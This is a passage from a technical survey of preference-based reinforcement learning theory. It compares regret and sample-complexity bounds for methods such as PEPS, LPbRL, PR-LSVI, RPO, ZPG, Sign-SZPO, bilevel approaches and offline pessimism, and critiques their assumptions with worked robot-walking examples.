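Xu and colleagues compare the leading terms and describe a trade-off between steps and comparisons. But for moderate ε, the term S⁴AH³/ε dominates in both versions. In the example it is 8 × 10¹³ steps, compared with 8 × 10¹¹ and 4 × 10⁹ for the leading terms. With 100 states, the second version saves a noticeable share of the steps only when ε is around 0.01 or smaller.

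The method's weak points are the small environments and the assumption about whole policies. The examples in section three show that the proportional margin can fail under a logistic ranker when outcomes are random. The learner also needs to know C₀ to set the bandits' accuracy. But the method does not depend on the exact shape of the link function.

In experiments with 32 runs per setting, PEPS outperformed Dueling Posterior Sampling on a 4×4 grid and on random environments with 20 states. The comparison somewhat favours PEPS, because Xu and colleagues scored the final policy, whereas the older algorithm aims to limit regret during learning. On the grid, PEPS almost always found the exact best policy at c = 0.001, but results varied widely at c = 1. The largest possible return on the grid is 2/3, so at c = 1 the ranker picks the better path at most 66% of the time. The extra noise brought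 no benefit in return on this grid, where luck doesn't affect which path is better.

### Dueling RL

Because Pacchiano and colleagues allow returns that aren't sums of per-step rewards, their policy class contains all history-dependent policies. They assume that the ranker follows the logistic model and that the return is linear in d known features of the whole trajectory.

Their algorithm, Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL), follows the three steps of the derivation above. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the regret is of order κd√T and doesn't depend on the number of states. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds a bonus for rarely visited state–action pairs, both when it selects the candidates and when it picks the pair to run. The regret is then of order

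κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + SH^(3/2)√(AdT).

The paper's abstract leaves κ out of both rates. A remark after the theorem for known transitions gives a √κ dependence, but it omits a term in the theorem's bound that grows with κd√T.

Pacchiano and colleagues define a second regret, based on how often the best policy would beat the policies played, and prove that it is equivalent to the usual one up to constants when returns are small. The equivalence relies on defining one policy's chance of beating another as σ of the difference in their *expected* returns. When labels compare single trajectories with random outcomes, the actual win rate is different, as in the example of the risky and safe policies. The main theorem doesn't use this definition.

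The algorithm's main weakness is computational, because it has to check which policies remain candidates and find the most uncertain pair. With 10 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, there are about a billion deterministic policies that depend on the state and the step. There are 4,210 possible histories, so there are 2^4210, or about 10^1267, deterministic policies that depend on the history.

Shrinking the policy class doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, explain that dynamic programming finds a best policy without listing all policies because the total reward is a sum over steps. The uncertainty about a pair of policies is the length of a vector, which isn't such a sum. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that maximising this kind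 of uncertainty is intractable even with finitely many states and actions.

### Randomised methods that can run

Adding random noise to the reward estimate leads a learner to explore without searching for the most uncertain pair. Each noisy estimate still assigns a reward to each step, so dynamic programming can find the best policy under that estimate.

Wu and Sun use this idea for linear Markov decision processes, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, does the following in each round:

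1. Fit the reward weights to the labels by maximum likelihood and add normally distributed noise, which is larger in directions that few comparisons have covered.
2. Estimate the value of each action step by step from the observed transitions, adding noise there too, and limit the estimates where the data are thin.
3. Run the resulting policy and the policy from the previous round.
4. Request a label only if reward models drawn from the current noise distribution disagree enough about which trajectory is better.

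Comparing a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy adds little regret, because the previous policy's regret is the same sum as the new policy's, shifted by one round. Christiano and colleagues instead drew both clips from the same policy in 2017, but Wu and Sun point out that as a policy becomes nearly deterministic, its trajectories look alike, so comparing two of them gives little information.

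The link can be any known increasing function whose slope stays between two positive constants. Wu and Sun describe PR-LSVI as the first algorithm for preference feedback that combines sublinear worst-case regret with polynomial running time, even with finitely many states and actions. Its regret bound is of order d³√(κT). Under the logistic link, κ grows exponentially with the episode length, which increases the bound.

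For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun propose a version of posterior sampling that draws both the reward and the dynamics from the learner's current beliefs. The guarantee requires both model classes to have a small eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many times a learner that fits all earlier observations can still predict badly in a new situation. The bound is on Bayesian regret, so it assumes a correct prior, and the method also requires computing the updated beliefs. With neural networks, the prior is not exactly correct and the updated beliefs cannot be computed exactly.

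Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do not require linear dynamics. Their Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO) also fits the weights, adds noise and compares the new policy with the previous one, but it passes the noisy reward to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. If that algorithm always returns a nearly best policy in polynomial time, the regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. A variant that only explores, without using the current estimate, has a guarantee for the final policy.

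Such solvers provably exist for finite and linear environments, but the neural-network methods people use in practice have no such guarantee. The regret also counts only the two policies run for each comparison, not the experience the solver needs. In simulations, RPO was competitive with learning from the true reward. A second version collects trajectory pairs in batches and selects the most informative ones, which reduces the number of labels needed and lets several people label at the same time.

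With 100 features, improving the rate from d³ to d^(3/2) cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a given average loss by a factor of about a million. The d^(3/2) rate still requires about 100 times as many rounds as the rate d of the intractable methods. In the known proofs, the extra factor of √d comes from random exploration.

### Adding a dataset from an imperfect rater

In practice, a learner often starts with existing labels. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, combine such a dataset with online comparisons and aim only for a good final policy. Two parameters, λ and β, describe the competence of the rater who produced the dataset. The rater judges trajectories by weights that differ from the true ones by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ per feature, and then makes logistic errors with rationality β = 1/c. The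 error in the weights is the same for every label, so collecting more labels from the same rater doesn't average it away.

Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) first uses the dataset to update a posterior over rewards and transitions. It then runs K online episodes much like those of Dueling Posterior Sampling and returns the best policy for the most probable model. PSPL allows for a rater of any competence, but computing the posterior requires λ and β, so the learner has to know or estimate them.

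The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions and a reward that is linear in known features. For a fixed dataset of N labels, its bound on the final policy's suboptimality gap is of order √(S²AH³/K) and shrinks exponentially as N grows.

Both parts of this result are hard to accept as printed. The bound on the rater's error rate falls when λ falls, so a rater who knows less about the reward would make fewer mistakes. This looks like a sign error. The dependence on N is a bigger problem, because no term in the theorem depends on which behaviour the dataset contains. If no recorded walk includes a hop, a million labels can't show whether hopping is best, yet with that many labels the bound would be close to zero after a few online episodes. Agnihotri and colleagues write that poor coverage raises the bound on the rater's errors, but the formula for that bound doesn't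 include coverage. The online rate also lacks β, although nearly random labels should slow learning.

The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Exact updating is impractical, so the experiments use an approximation that gives each label a random weight of 0 or 1 and refits the model. In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, with five runs per setting, the final policy improved as λ, β or N increased, and the method beat both Dueling Posterior Sampling and LPbRL. The comparison with LPbRL isn't equal, because LPbRL received none of the offline labels. On a dataset of human preferences between generated images, the method scored higher than Dueling Posterior Sampling. Agnihotri and colleagues left out LPbRL there because its confidence sets grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

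### The guarantees side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms. T is the number of rounds, except in the first row, where it is the number of environment steps. The optimistic algorithm in the fifth row comes from Chen, Zhong and others (2022), and its rate is the one Schlaginhaufen and colleagues quote.

| Algorithm | Ranker | Environment and policies | Guarantee | Role of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
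| Dueling Posterior Sampling | Linear link | Finite; policy may depend on the step | Regret S√(2AT log A), asymptotic | Hidden in the units of reward |
| PPS (with simulator) | Proportional margin, strong transitivity | Finite; policy may depend on the step | Within ε after H²SA/ε² comparisons | Hidden in C₀ |
| PEPS (no simulator) | Same, plus triangle inequality in one version | Finite; policy may depend on the step | Within ε after H²SA/ε² or HS²A/ε² comparisons | Hidden in C₀ |
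| LPbRL (known transitions) | Logistic | Linear trajectory features; history-dependent policies | Regret κd√T | In the theorem, not in the abstract |
| Chen, Zhong and others | Linear link | Linear | Regret d√(HT) | Removed by the linear link |
| PR-LSVI | Known link with bounded slope | Linear | Regret d³√(κT) | Explicit |
| RPO | Logistic | Linear rewards; any dynamics the solver can handle | Regret √(κd³T) | Explicit |
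| PSPL | Logistic, with errors in the rater's weights | Finite; policy may depend on the step | Final gap √(S²AH³/K) | Absent from the online rate |

The same difficulty can be present even when κ does not appear in the bound. The linear link has slope 1/(2c) at temperature c, and Novoseller and colleagues set this slope to 1 by rescaling the reward. In the original units, their regret bound is 2c times larger, and a linear link requires c to be at least the largest gap in return. The walking robot's returns differ by up to 6 metres, so for it this factor is at least 12. Under the same link, C₀ = 1/(2c), so the comparison counts of Xu and colleagues grow by a factor of 4c², which is at least 144 for the robot. These factors are much smaller than those of the logistic link, but only because a linear ranker makes many mistakes even on fairly obvious pairs.

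The explicit bounds aren't directly comparable either, because Pacchiano and colleagues compute κ from the largest return of a single trajectory, while Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the largest possible difference between two returns, which is twice as large. This mismatch hides the improvement from κ to √κ. If no return exceeds 6 in size, the first calculation gives κ ≈ 405 and the second gives √κ ≈ 403. The improvement is clear when both use the same range, as in a ten-step version of the robot's task with two features and return differences of up to 20. Ignoring constants and logarithms, κd√T falls below the worst possible regret only after about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds, while √(κd³T) does so after about 10 million. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that a more refined confidence region can avoid the √κ factor, but that the factor then reappears in the regret bound.

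### When the ranker departs from the noise model

Suppose the ranker also reverses each label with probability f, which the learner doesn't know. A linear link with temperature c then becomes a linear link with temperature c/(1 − 2f). Dueling Posterior Sampling therefore keeps its guarantee, but its regret bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f), which is 1.25 at 10% flips and 5 at 40%. For the policy search methods, C₀ is multiplied by 1 − 2f. If the learner sets its accuracy with the old C₀, the final policy is within ε/(1 − 2f) of the best instead of within ε.

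Methods that fit a logistic curve have no such protection. If f is known, Wu and Sun's theorem still applies with the corrected link, and κ grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f). If f is unknown, the confidence region shrinks around the wrong weights. Comparing the competing policies directly reduces the problem. In the earlier example with 20% flips, a learner that scored each trajectory against a fixed baseline preferred a certain 1.5 to an even chance of 4 or 0. If it compares the gamble with the certain option instead, the estimated gaps are about 1.12 and −0.80. Their average is positive, so the learner correctly prefers the gamble.

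But the learner can still fail when a gamble has rare large wins. Suppose the gamble returns 8 more than the certain option 20% of the time and 1 less otherwise, so it is better by 0.8 on average. If 20% of the rankings are flipped, the estimated gaps are about 1.39 and −0.57, and the gamble seems worse by 0.18 on average. The learner settles on the certain option and loses an average of 0.8 with each policy it runs, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

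*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) models such departures. Labels come from M sources, and a budget ω limits how far their preferences may deviate in total from the ideal ones over K episodes. Each label compares the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed, known policy, such as an approved controller, and the return may depend on the whole trajectory. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on regret that scale in the same way with K, M and ω, so no algorithm can achieve better scaling in these quantities. However, labels flipped at a constant rate deviate from the ideal preferences in every episode, so the budget needed to cover them grows in proportion to K.

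## Methods that improve a parametrised policy step by step

No known solver for neural networks has the guarantee that the online algorithms of the previous section need. A policy network turns the current state into action probabilities using d parameters θ, and practitioners train it by gradient ascent on the expected return J(θ). Because J is not concave in θ, gradient ascent can stall at a policy far worse than the best one. The usual theorem therefore bounds the gradient norm ‖∇J(θ)‖ rather than the suboptimality gap.

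### When a stationary point is good enough

A bound on the gradient becomes a bound on the gap if the objective satisfies gradient domination, which means that for every θ

J* − J(θ) ≤ (‖∇J(θ)‖ + ε′)/m,

where J* is the best return in the policy class, m is a positive constant and ε′ is a small error. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization*, list conditions on the policy class that imply this:

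- Smoothness: the gradient of log π, the logarithm of an action's probability, is bounded and changes at a bounded rate as θ changes.
- Non-degenerate Fisher information: the average of ∇log π ∇log πᵀ over the policy's own states and actions has no eigenvalue below some positive constant. Every change of parameters then changes the behaviour.
- Small approximation error: some weighted sum of the entries of ∇log π predicts how much better each action is than the policy's average in that state. The error ε′ grows with the error of this prediction.

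The Fisher condition is the hardest to meet. For the robot without a step counter, which takes a long step with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the Fisher information is p(1 − p). The robot's return rises with θ everywhere, so there is no bad stationary point. But at p = 0.01 the Fisher information is only 0.0099, and the gap of 0.46 metres is about 60 times the gradient. This ratio grows without limit as θ falls, so no single m works for every θ. In a neural network, if all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect on the policy, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue and the condition fails completely. The condition can hold at best in a restricted region of the parameters.

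### Estimating the gradient from comparisons

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate the gradient of the true return directly from labels, without a reward model. "Zeroth-order" means that the method uses only differences in the objective's value, not its derivatives. Each iteration of their algorithm, ZPG, has five steps:

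1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and form a perturbed policy with parameters θ + μv.
2. Run both policies N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask M rankers about each pair and record the share pₙ who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory. Keep pₙ a little away from 0 and 1.
4. Convert each share into a difference in return with the inverse link, σ⁻¹(pₙ), and average over the pairs to get Δ̂.
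5. Move θ by a small multiple of (d/μ)·Δ̂·v.

One such method perturbs the policy's parameters in a random direction, then moves them towards the perturbed policy if it did better and away from it otherwise. A single random direction is a poor estimate of the gradient, but the average of the steps over many directions approximates it.

Returns lie between 0 and the episode length H, and the theorem assumes that the link is known and J is smooth. A policy drawn at random from the T iterations then satisfies

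E‖∇J‖² = O(Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N).

The three terms come from the limited number of steps, rankers per pair and pairs per step, and all of them vanish with more data. Reaching a squared gradient of ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ labels, so halving ε multiplies the labels by about 32. For a small network with 6,000 parameters, d⁸ alone is about 10³⁰. Zhang and Ying argue that practical problems are much easier than this worst case, partly because fine-tuning a large network often changes it in only a few effective directions.

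The bound also omits the curvature constant κ, because the theorem treats the steepest slope of σ⁻¹ as a fixed number. But under the logistic link, this slope grows exponentially with H.

The perturbation distance μ has to be moderate. Ordinary zeroth-order methods make it tiny so that the difference quotient is accurate, but step 5 of ZPG multiplies the errors in the estimated returns by d/μ, so a tiny μ would amplify them. For the walking robot at p = 0.01, raising θ by 0.5 adds only about 5 millimetres to the average distance. If each label compares one walk from each policy and c = 1, a majority vote needs about 260,000 labels to get the direction right with 95% reliability. Raising θ by 3 adds 11 centimetres, so about 600 labels are enough. But with thousands of parameters, a perturbation that large can move the policy out of the region where the gradient describes the return well.

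Zhang and Ying tested ZPG with labels from simulated logistic rankers on a 5×5 grid where random disturbances sometimes change the agent's action. ZPG reached a final return of 1.94 ± 0.09, compared with 1.80 for a reward model combined with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels using a formula that holds only for deterministic transitions, reached −4.13. A version of DPO that collects new labels during training reached 1.71. Each update used a million labels, from 1,000 pairs with 1,000 rankers per pair.

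ZPG is proven only to reach a stationary point. Zhang and Ying conjecture that it would reach the best policy if J were concave or satisfied the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a form of gradient domination that uses the squared gradient, but they call these assumptions questionable in practice.

### Using only the sign of the comparison

ZPG is biased when its link function is wrong. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids this by estimating only which of the two policies is better. The learner doesn't need to know the link function, which can be any smooth, strictly increasing σ with σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) and a positive slope at zero.

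The algorithm draws v from a normal distribution and collects N pairs of batches, with D trajectories from each policy in a pair. For each pair, the ranker states which batch has the higher average return. The algorithm takes a majority vote over the N labels, then adds αv to θ if the perturbed policy won and subtracts αv if it lost, where α is the step size. With a suitable μ, the expected gradient norm of a policy drawn at random from training, with larger weights on earlier iterations, is at most

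√d · Õ(√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0)·N^(1/4)) + √ε*_D),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. This bounds the norm itself, whereas ZPG's theorem bounds its square.

The term √(H/T) is the usual error of zeroth-order ascent, and halving it takes four times as many iterations. The other two terms arise because labels do not reliably show differences in return smaller than some value x. A perturbation of length μ changes the return by roughly μ‖∇J‖, so the learner can find the uphill direction only while ‖∇J‖ is above about x/μ. A larger μ lowers this threshold but adds an error of about μd from the curvature of J. The best compromise is μ = √(x/d), which leaves an error of about √(dx).

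One part of x comes from the finite vote and is about √2/(σ′(0)√N). For a logistic ranker with c = 1, it is 0.58 with 100 votes and 0.057 with 10,000. Halving its term in the bound takes 16 times as many votes. A less expert ranker has a smaller slope σ′(0). Under the logistic link this slope is 1/(4c), so doubling the temperature c quadruples the votes needed for the same accuracy. The theorem also covers rankers who reverse labels at an unknown constant rate f below 1/2, because the resulting link still meets all the assumptions. The slope shrinks by the factor 1 − 2f, so the required votes grow by 1/(1 − 2f)², as in the search for a von Neumann winner. Unlike κ, the slope at zero does not get worse as episodes get longer.

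More iterations and more votes don't remove the last term. The constant ε*_D is the difference in expected return above which the ranker's labels on batches of size D reliably favour the better policy. The paper defines it as the largest such threshold, but it must be the smallest. If ε*_D is positive, the ranker may favour the worse of two similar policies in most comparisons. When it does, more votes make the wrong choice more likely.

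Zhang and Ying illustrate this with two policies. The first always returns 1. The second returns 2 with probability ε and otherwise takes a gamble that returns 5 one time in five and 0 the rest of the time, so it is better by ε on average. With D = 1, an error-free ranker favours the second policy only if ε is above 0.375, and a logistic ranker with c = 1 only if ε is above 0.277. At c = 5 the threshold falls to about 0.04, by the same effect that put the risky policy ahead of the safe one in the earlier example. Under a linear link, ε*_D is zero, and constant flips leave it unchanged.

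A noisier logistic ranker can therefore need more votes but leave a smaller permanent error. This complicates Zhang and Ying's advice to sharpen the ranker by having several people vote on each pair. Voting raises σ′(0), but it also makes the link more like a step function. In the example, a large panel of logistic rankers would push the threshold from 0.277 towards 0.375. Asking the same people about new pairs instead increases N without this side effect.

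As batches grow, ε*_D shrinks in proportion to H/√D, so halving the last term takes batches 16 times as large. However, few people could judge the average quality of 16 clips, let alone hundreds. ZPG has no such permanent error because the link function is known, which lets it recover the size of each difference from the share of rankers who prefer one trajectory.

### Tests with a wrong link function

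In the 2026 version of *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with rankers that followed either a logistic or a linear link. ZPG, online DPO and the reward model with PPO always assumed the logistic link. An evolution strategy, which keeps a perturbed policy whenever the rankers prefer it, did not assume a link. The table shows the average return of the final policy over 50 runs.

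| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic ranker | HalfCheetah, linear ranker | Hopper, logistic ranker | Hopper, linear ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the linear ranker, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. This is consistent with the theory, but a wrong link is not the only possible cause. The evolution strategy lost 415 points on Hopper even though it uses no link. The linear rankers were also less sensitive to small differences, with a slope at zero a third lower than that of the logistic rankers on HalfCheetah and a fifth lower on Hopper. On Hopper, the confidence intervals of Sign-SZPO and ZPG under the linear ranker overlap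 slightly.

The experiment tested a wrong link function more than it tested noisy labels. Each update compared only one trajectory from each policy, but 101 simulated rankers judged the pair. On HalfCheetah, a single linear ranker picks the better of two trajectories 100 points apart 55% of the time, while a majority of 101 picks it about 84% of the time. The theorem also does not cover the experiment, because its bound is undefined for fewer than eight votes. The bound contains ς⁻¹(√(2/N)), and ς = σ − 1/2 never exceeds 1/2. Zhang and Ying attribute the good results to nearly deterministic environments and regular rewards, which keep ε*_D small.

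On the disturbed grid with logistic rankers, Sign-SZPO almost matched the best methods that were given the link. With linear rankers, it learned faster than ZPG but reached a similar final return. On a pole-balancing task, it learned faster as the number of pairs per update rose from 1 to 64.

When Zhang and Ying tested a reward model with PPO, they spent half of the method's trajectories on fitting the reward before policy training and then kept the reward fixed, which had already worked poorly for Christiano and colleagues. Its poor scores therefore don't show that reward models fail in general.

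### Refitting the reward while the policy trains

Deep learning systems usually interleave reward fitting with policy training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Each process can converge if the other is held fixed. Gradient ascent on a fixed reward approaches a stationary point, and maximum likelihood on a fixed distribution of pairs approaches the best fit to the labels. When the two are interleaved, however, each refit changes the policy's objective, and each policy update changes the pairs used in the next refit.

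The loop can therefore converge to a suboptimal policy. Suppose the learned reward again values a successful long step only slightly more than a short one, so the robot takes only short steps. Its walks are then all identical, so every new label is a coin toss and cannot improve the reward model. The policy and the reward model have both converged, but the robot walks 3 metres instead of 3.63. Old labels help only if they cover long steps well enough to correct the estimate. The algorithms of the previous section avoid this problem by exploring behaviour whose reward is uncertain.

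The loop may also never settle. In the earlier example, 20% of comparisons were flipped and the logistic fit did not account for the flips. It ranked a gamble and a certain option one way when fitted to comparisons with a baseline, and the opposite way when fitted to all six pairs. If each policy tends to generate the pairs that favour the other, training can switch between the two policies indefinitely, even though every fit converges.

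If the reward class contains the true reward and the link function is correct, the true reward is a fixed point of the loop, because it is a best fit to unlimited labels on any distribution of pairs. This does not guarantee that the loop reaches it.

### Two-level analyses

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual refit optimises the wrong objective because it ignores how the reward affects the data. They write the problem as bilevel optimisation. The lower level finds the best policy θ*(ν) for a reward with parameters ν. The upper level chooses ν to maximise the average log-likelihood of labels on pairs that θ*(ν) generates.

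The gradient of the upper objective then includes a term for how the best policy shifts when the reward changes. Differentiating the lower level's optimality condition gives

∇θ*(ν) = −∇²_νθ J · (∇²_θ J)⁻¹,

which requires second derivatives of the return and the inverse of a large matrix. For their algorithm, A-PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues claim a convergence rate of order 1/T over T episodes. On simulated robots, it needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods to solve a task.

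The theory requires a unique best θ for every reward, so Chakraborty and colleagues restrict it to tabular and softmax policies, which excludes most networks used in practice. Even the robot without a step counter, whose policy is a softmax over two actions, has no finite best θ, because its return keeps rising as θ grows. Adding a penalty for nearly deterministic behaviour would create a finite optimum.

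The upper objective has another weakness. A reward can raise the average log-likelihood either by predicting labels better or by leading to a policy whose trajectories are easier to tell apart. Suppose the robot has a step counter and the ranker follows the logistic model with c = 1. With the true weights of 1 for a short step and 2 for a long one, the average log-likelihood is about −0.42. With weights of 1 and 2.4, the best policy takes only long steps, so its walks differ more in distance and the average log-likelihood rises to about −0.33. The bilevel objective therefore favours a wrong reward, whose policy covers 3.47 metres, over the true reward, whose policy covers 3.63. The ordinary refit doesn't have this bias because it treats the pairs as given.

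Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid second derivatives by optimising the reward and the policy together, with a penalty of λ times the amount by which the policy falls short of the best one for the current reward. They prove that local and global solutions of the penalised problem approximately solve the original one. To keep the policy's shortfall below δ, λ must be at least of order 1/δ, and reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of λ/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Each iteration also contains an inner loop of policy optimisation. The environment must have finitely many states and actions.

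Gaur and colleagues extend the penalty approach to neural networks and claim the first global convergence rate for this setting. Their algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples to bring the squared gap in the upper objective below ε, so halving the gap itself takes 128 times as many samples. Errors from the limited policy and value networks remain, and one of them shrinks only as m^(−1/6), where m is the width of the value network.

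Gaur and colleagues' result depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume gradient domination of the upper objective itself, which rules out bad stationary points in the reward fit. They also assume that the distance from any θ to the best θ is at most a constant times the loss in return. This makes the best θ unique, whereas a neural network normally has several, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the policy. The condition also fails near a smooth maximum inside the parameter range, where the loss in return shrinks with the square of the distance, so no constant is large enough.

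The guarantee is about the reward fit, not the true return, and the fit is questionable when labels are noisy. Gaur and colleagues score a prediction by the probability it gave to the observed label, instead of the logarithm of that probability. If the ranker prefers A to B 73% of the time, the prediction with the best expected score is a 100% chance that A is preferred, so the fitted reward exaggerates the difference between A and B.

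Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) removes the convexity assumption from the method that differentiates the best policy, and includes learning from preferences as a special case. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the sample count to order ε⁻³ for parametrised policies. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out that most analyses still assume an unconstrained lower level. Those analyses therefore don't establish convergence for, say, a robot that must keep its risk of falling below a fixed limit while it learns from rankings.

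## Learning from a fixed set of rankings, clean or corrupted

Sometimes a robot is too dangerous or too expensive to run during training, and the learner has only rankings collected earlier. It then keeps errors in its reward estimate that an online learner would discover. Early theorems for this setting assume that the labels contain only the ranker's ordinary noise, while later ones cover data in which an attacker has changed some of the records.

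### Pessimism over a confidence set

Suppose again that the walking robot can hop. A hop covers 0.8 metres and never fails, so three hops cover 2.4 metres, while three short steps cover 3 metres. The expert follows the logistic model with c = 1. Thousands of labels have determined the rewards of short and long steps, but only four labels compare three hops with three short steps, and the expert favoured hopping in three of them. The probability that he favours hopping at least three times out of four is 13%.

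The maximum-likelihood estimate puts the hopping walk log 3 ≈ 1.1 metres ahead of the short steps, which makes each hop worth 1.37 metres. The best policy under this estimate hops twice and then takes a long step, with a predicted return of 4.23 metres. It actually covers 3.1 metres, while the truly best policy covers 3.63. The optimiser favours the behaviour that the few labels overrate by chance.

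A pessimistic learner keeps every reward that fits the labels almost as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the least favourable reward in this set. If it accepts a log-likelihood up to 2 below the maximum, the value of the hopping walk ranges from 1.0 metres below that of three short steps to 4.2 metres above it. At the lower end a hop is worth only 0.67, so the learner avoids hopping and chooses a short step followed by two long ones, which is the best policy.

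Suppose the confidence set contains the true reward. The learned policy's true value is then at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of any target policy, because the learner chose the policy with the highest worst-case value. The loss relative to the target is therefore at most the amount by which the least favourable reward undervalues the target, and errors about other policies do not affect this bound. However, the learner also avoids behaviour that is good but rarely recorded. If a hop really were worth 1.37, the cautious robot would give up 0.6 metres.

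### A guarantee for general reward models

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this argument into an algorithm called FREEHAND. The reward may be any function of the whole trajectory, such as a neural network's score, and the learner may choose any history-dependent policy. Zhu and colleagues had proved a similar result only for linear rewards. In the basic version, the learner knows the transition probabilities and does the following:

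1. Fit a reward r̂ to the N labelled pairs by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that of r̂.
3. Return the policy that maximises, over all policies π, the smallest value of J(π; r) − E_ref[r] among the rewards r in this set.

J(π; r) is the expected return of π under reward r, and E_ref[r] is the average return of a fixed reference distribution of trajectories. Subtracting E_ref[r] is necessary because labels determine only differences in return. Without it, a reward in the set could give every policy a low expected return by subtracting a constant from all returns.

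The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that returns lie between 0 and a known maximum, and that the learner knows the link function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to a target policy is then at most

C·κ·√(c·log(M/δ)/N),

where c is a constant, κ is the curvature constant and M measures the size of the reward class. For d linear features, log M is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

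For a candidate reward r, let e be the error in the return difference that r predicts for a pair of trajectories. Each candidate reward has a ratio: the average of e when one trajectory comes from the target policy and the other from the reference distribution, divided by the root-mean-square of e over the pairs in the data. The coverage coefficient C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if no candidate reward makes the average positive. A large C means that some reward can fit the recorded pairs well and still be badly wrong about the target policy.

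If one recorded pair in 250 compares hopping with short steps, and hopping has its own weight, C is about 16 for a target that always hops. The required number of labels grows with C², so 250 times as many labels are needed as if every pair showed hopping. C is zero when the target is the reference behaviour. So if the reference is the behaviour that produced the data, the learned policy is at least as good as that behaviour, provided the confidence set contains the true reward.

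Zhan and colleagues also cover unknown transitions. The learner fits a transition model to the recorded steps, keeps a confidence set around it, and plans for the worst combination of reward and transitions. This adds a second error term that also shrinks as 1/√N. For this term, the data need to cover only single steps, because they include every transition.

### Why the data must cover the target

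The dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Suppose only a fraction 1/C₁ of the recorded walks shows the behaviour the target would choose, and its return is either slightly above or slightly below that of the alternative. Only about N/C₁ of the N labels are then informative about the choice, so no learner can reliably detect a difference much smaller than √(C₁/N). Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √((C₁ − 1)/N) for large N, where C₁ is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target and its probability in the data. Their upper bound nearly matches this, since C is at most √C₁ when the reference is one of the data distributions.

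Trajectory coverage is a demanding condition. If the recorded behaviour chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, it would produce any particular sequence of actions about once in a million trajectories. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, it is usually enough for the data to contain each state-action pair that the target policy uses.

With rankings, learning can fail completely even when single-step coverage is excellent. Suppose one of the robot's legs is broken, so a push with the good leg gains a metre and a push with the broken one gains nothing. Half of the recorded two-step walks push left and then right, and the other half push right and then left, so each leg appears at each step in half of the walks. Every walk covers exactly one metre, so either walk in a pair is equally likely to be ranked higher, and no number of labels shows which leg is good. The best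 policy uses the good leg twice and covers two metres. The lower-bound proof of Zhan and colleagues uses a dataset of this kind, and the loss doesn't shrink as N grows.

Labels that compare single actions avoid this problem. Zhan and colleagues also analyse an expert who compares two actions in the same state by the return each would give if the rest of the episode were played optimally. The data then only need to cover the states that the optimal policy visits, with some variety in the actions compared there. The curvature constant also depends on the difference in value between two actions, which can be far smaller than the difference between two whole returns. If the best action always leads the others by a fixed margin, the loss shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. But the expert must know the return of optimal play after each action, which is close to knowing the solution.

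### When coverage of single steps is enough

In the broken-leg dataset, the robot's second push depends on its first. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume instead that both trajectories in every pair come from one policy whose actions depend only on the current state and the step. A robot that chose its leg independently at each step would also produce walks with two left pushes and walks with two right pushes, each a quarter of the time, and comparing these would reveal the good leg.

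Under this assumption, state–action coverage is enough. Let C_sa be the largest ratio between how often the target policy and the data policy take any given action in any given state. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the gap to the target after n labelled pairs is of order

H²·√(C_sa/n),

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the comparison model. With 20 steps, C_sa = 2 and a target accuracy of 2 (a tenth of the largest possible return), this gives about 80,000 pairs before constants.

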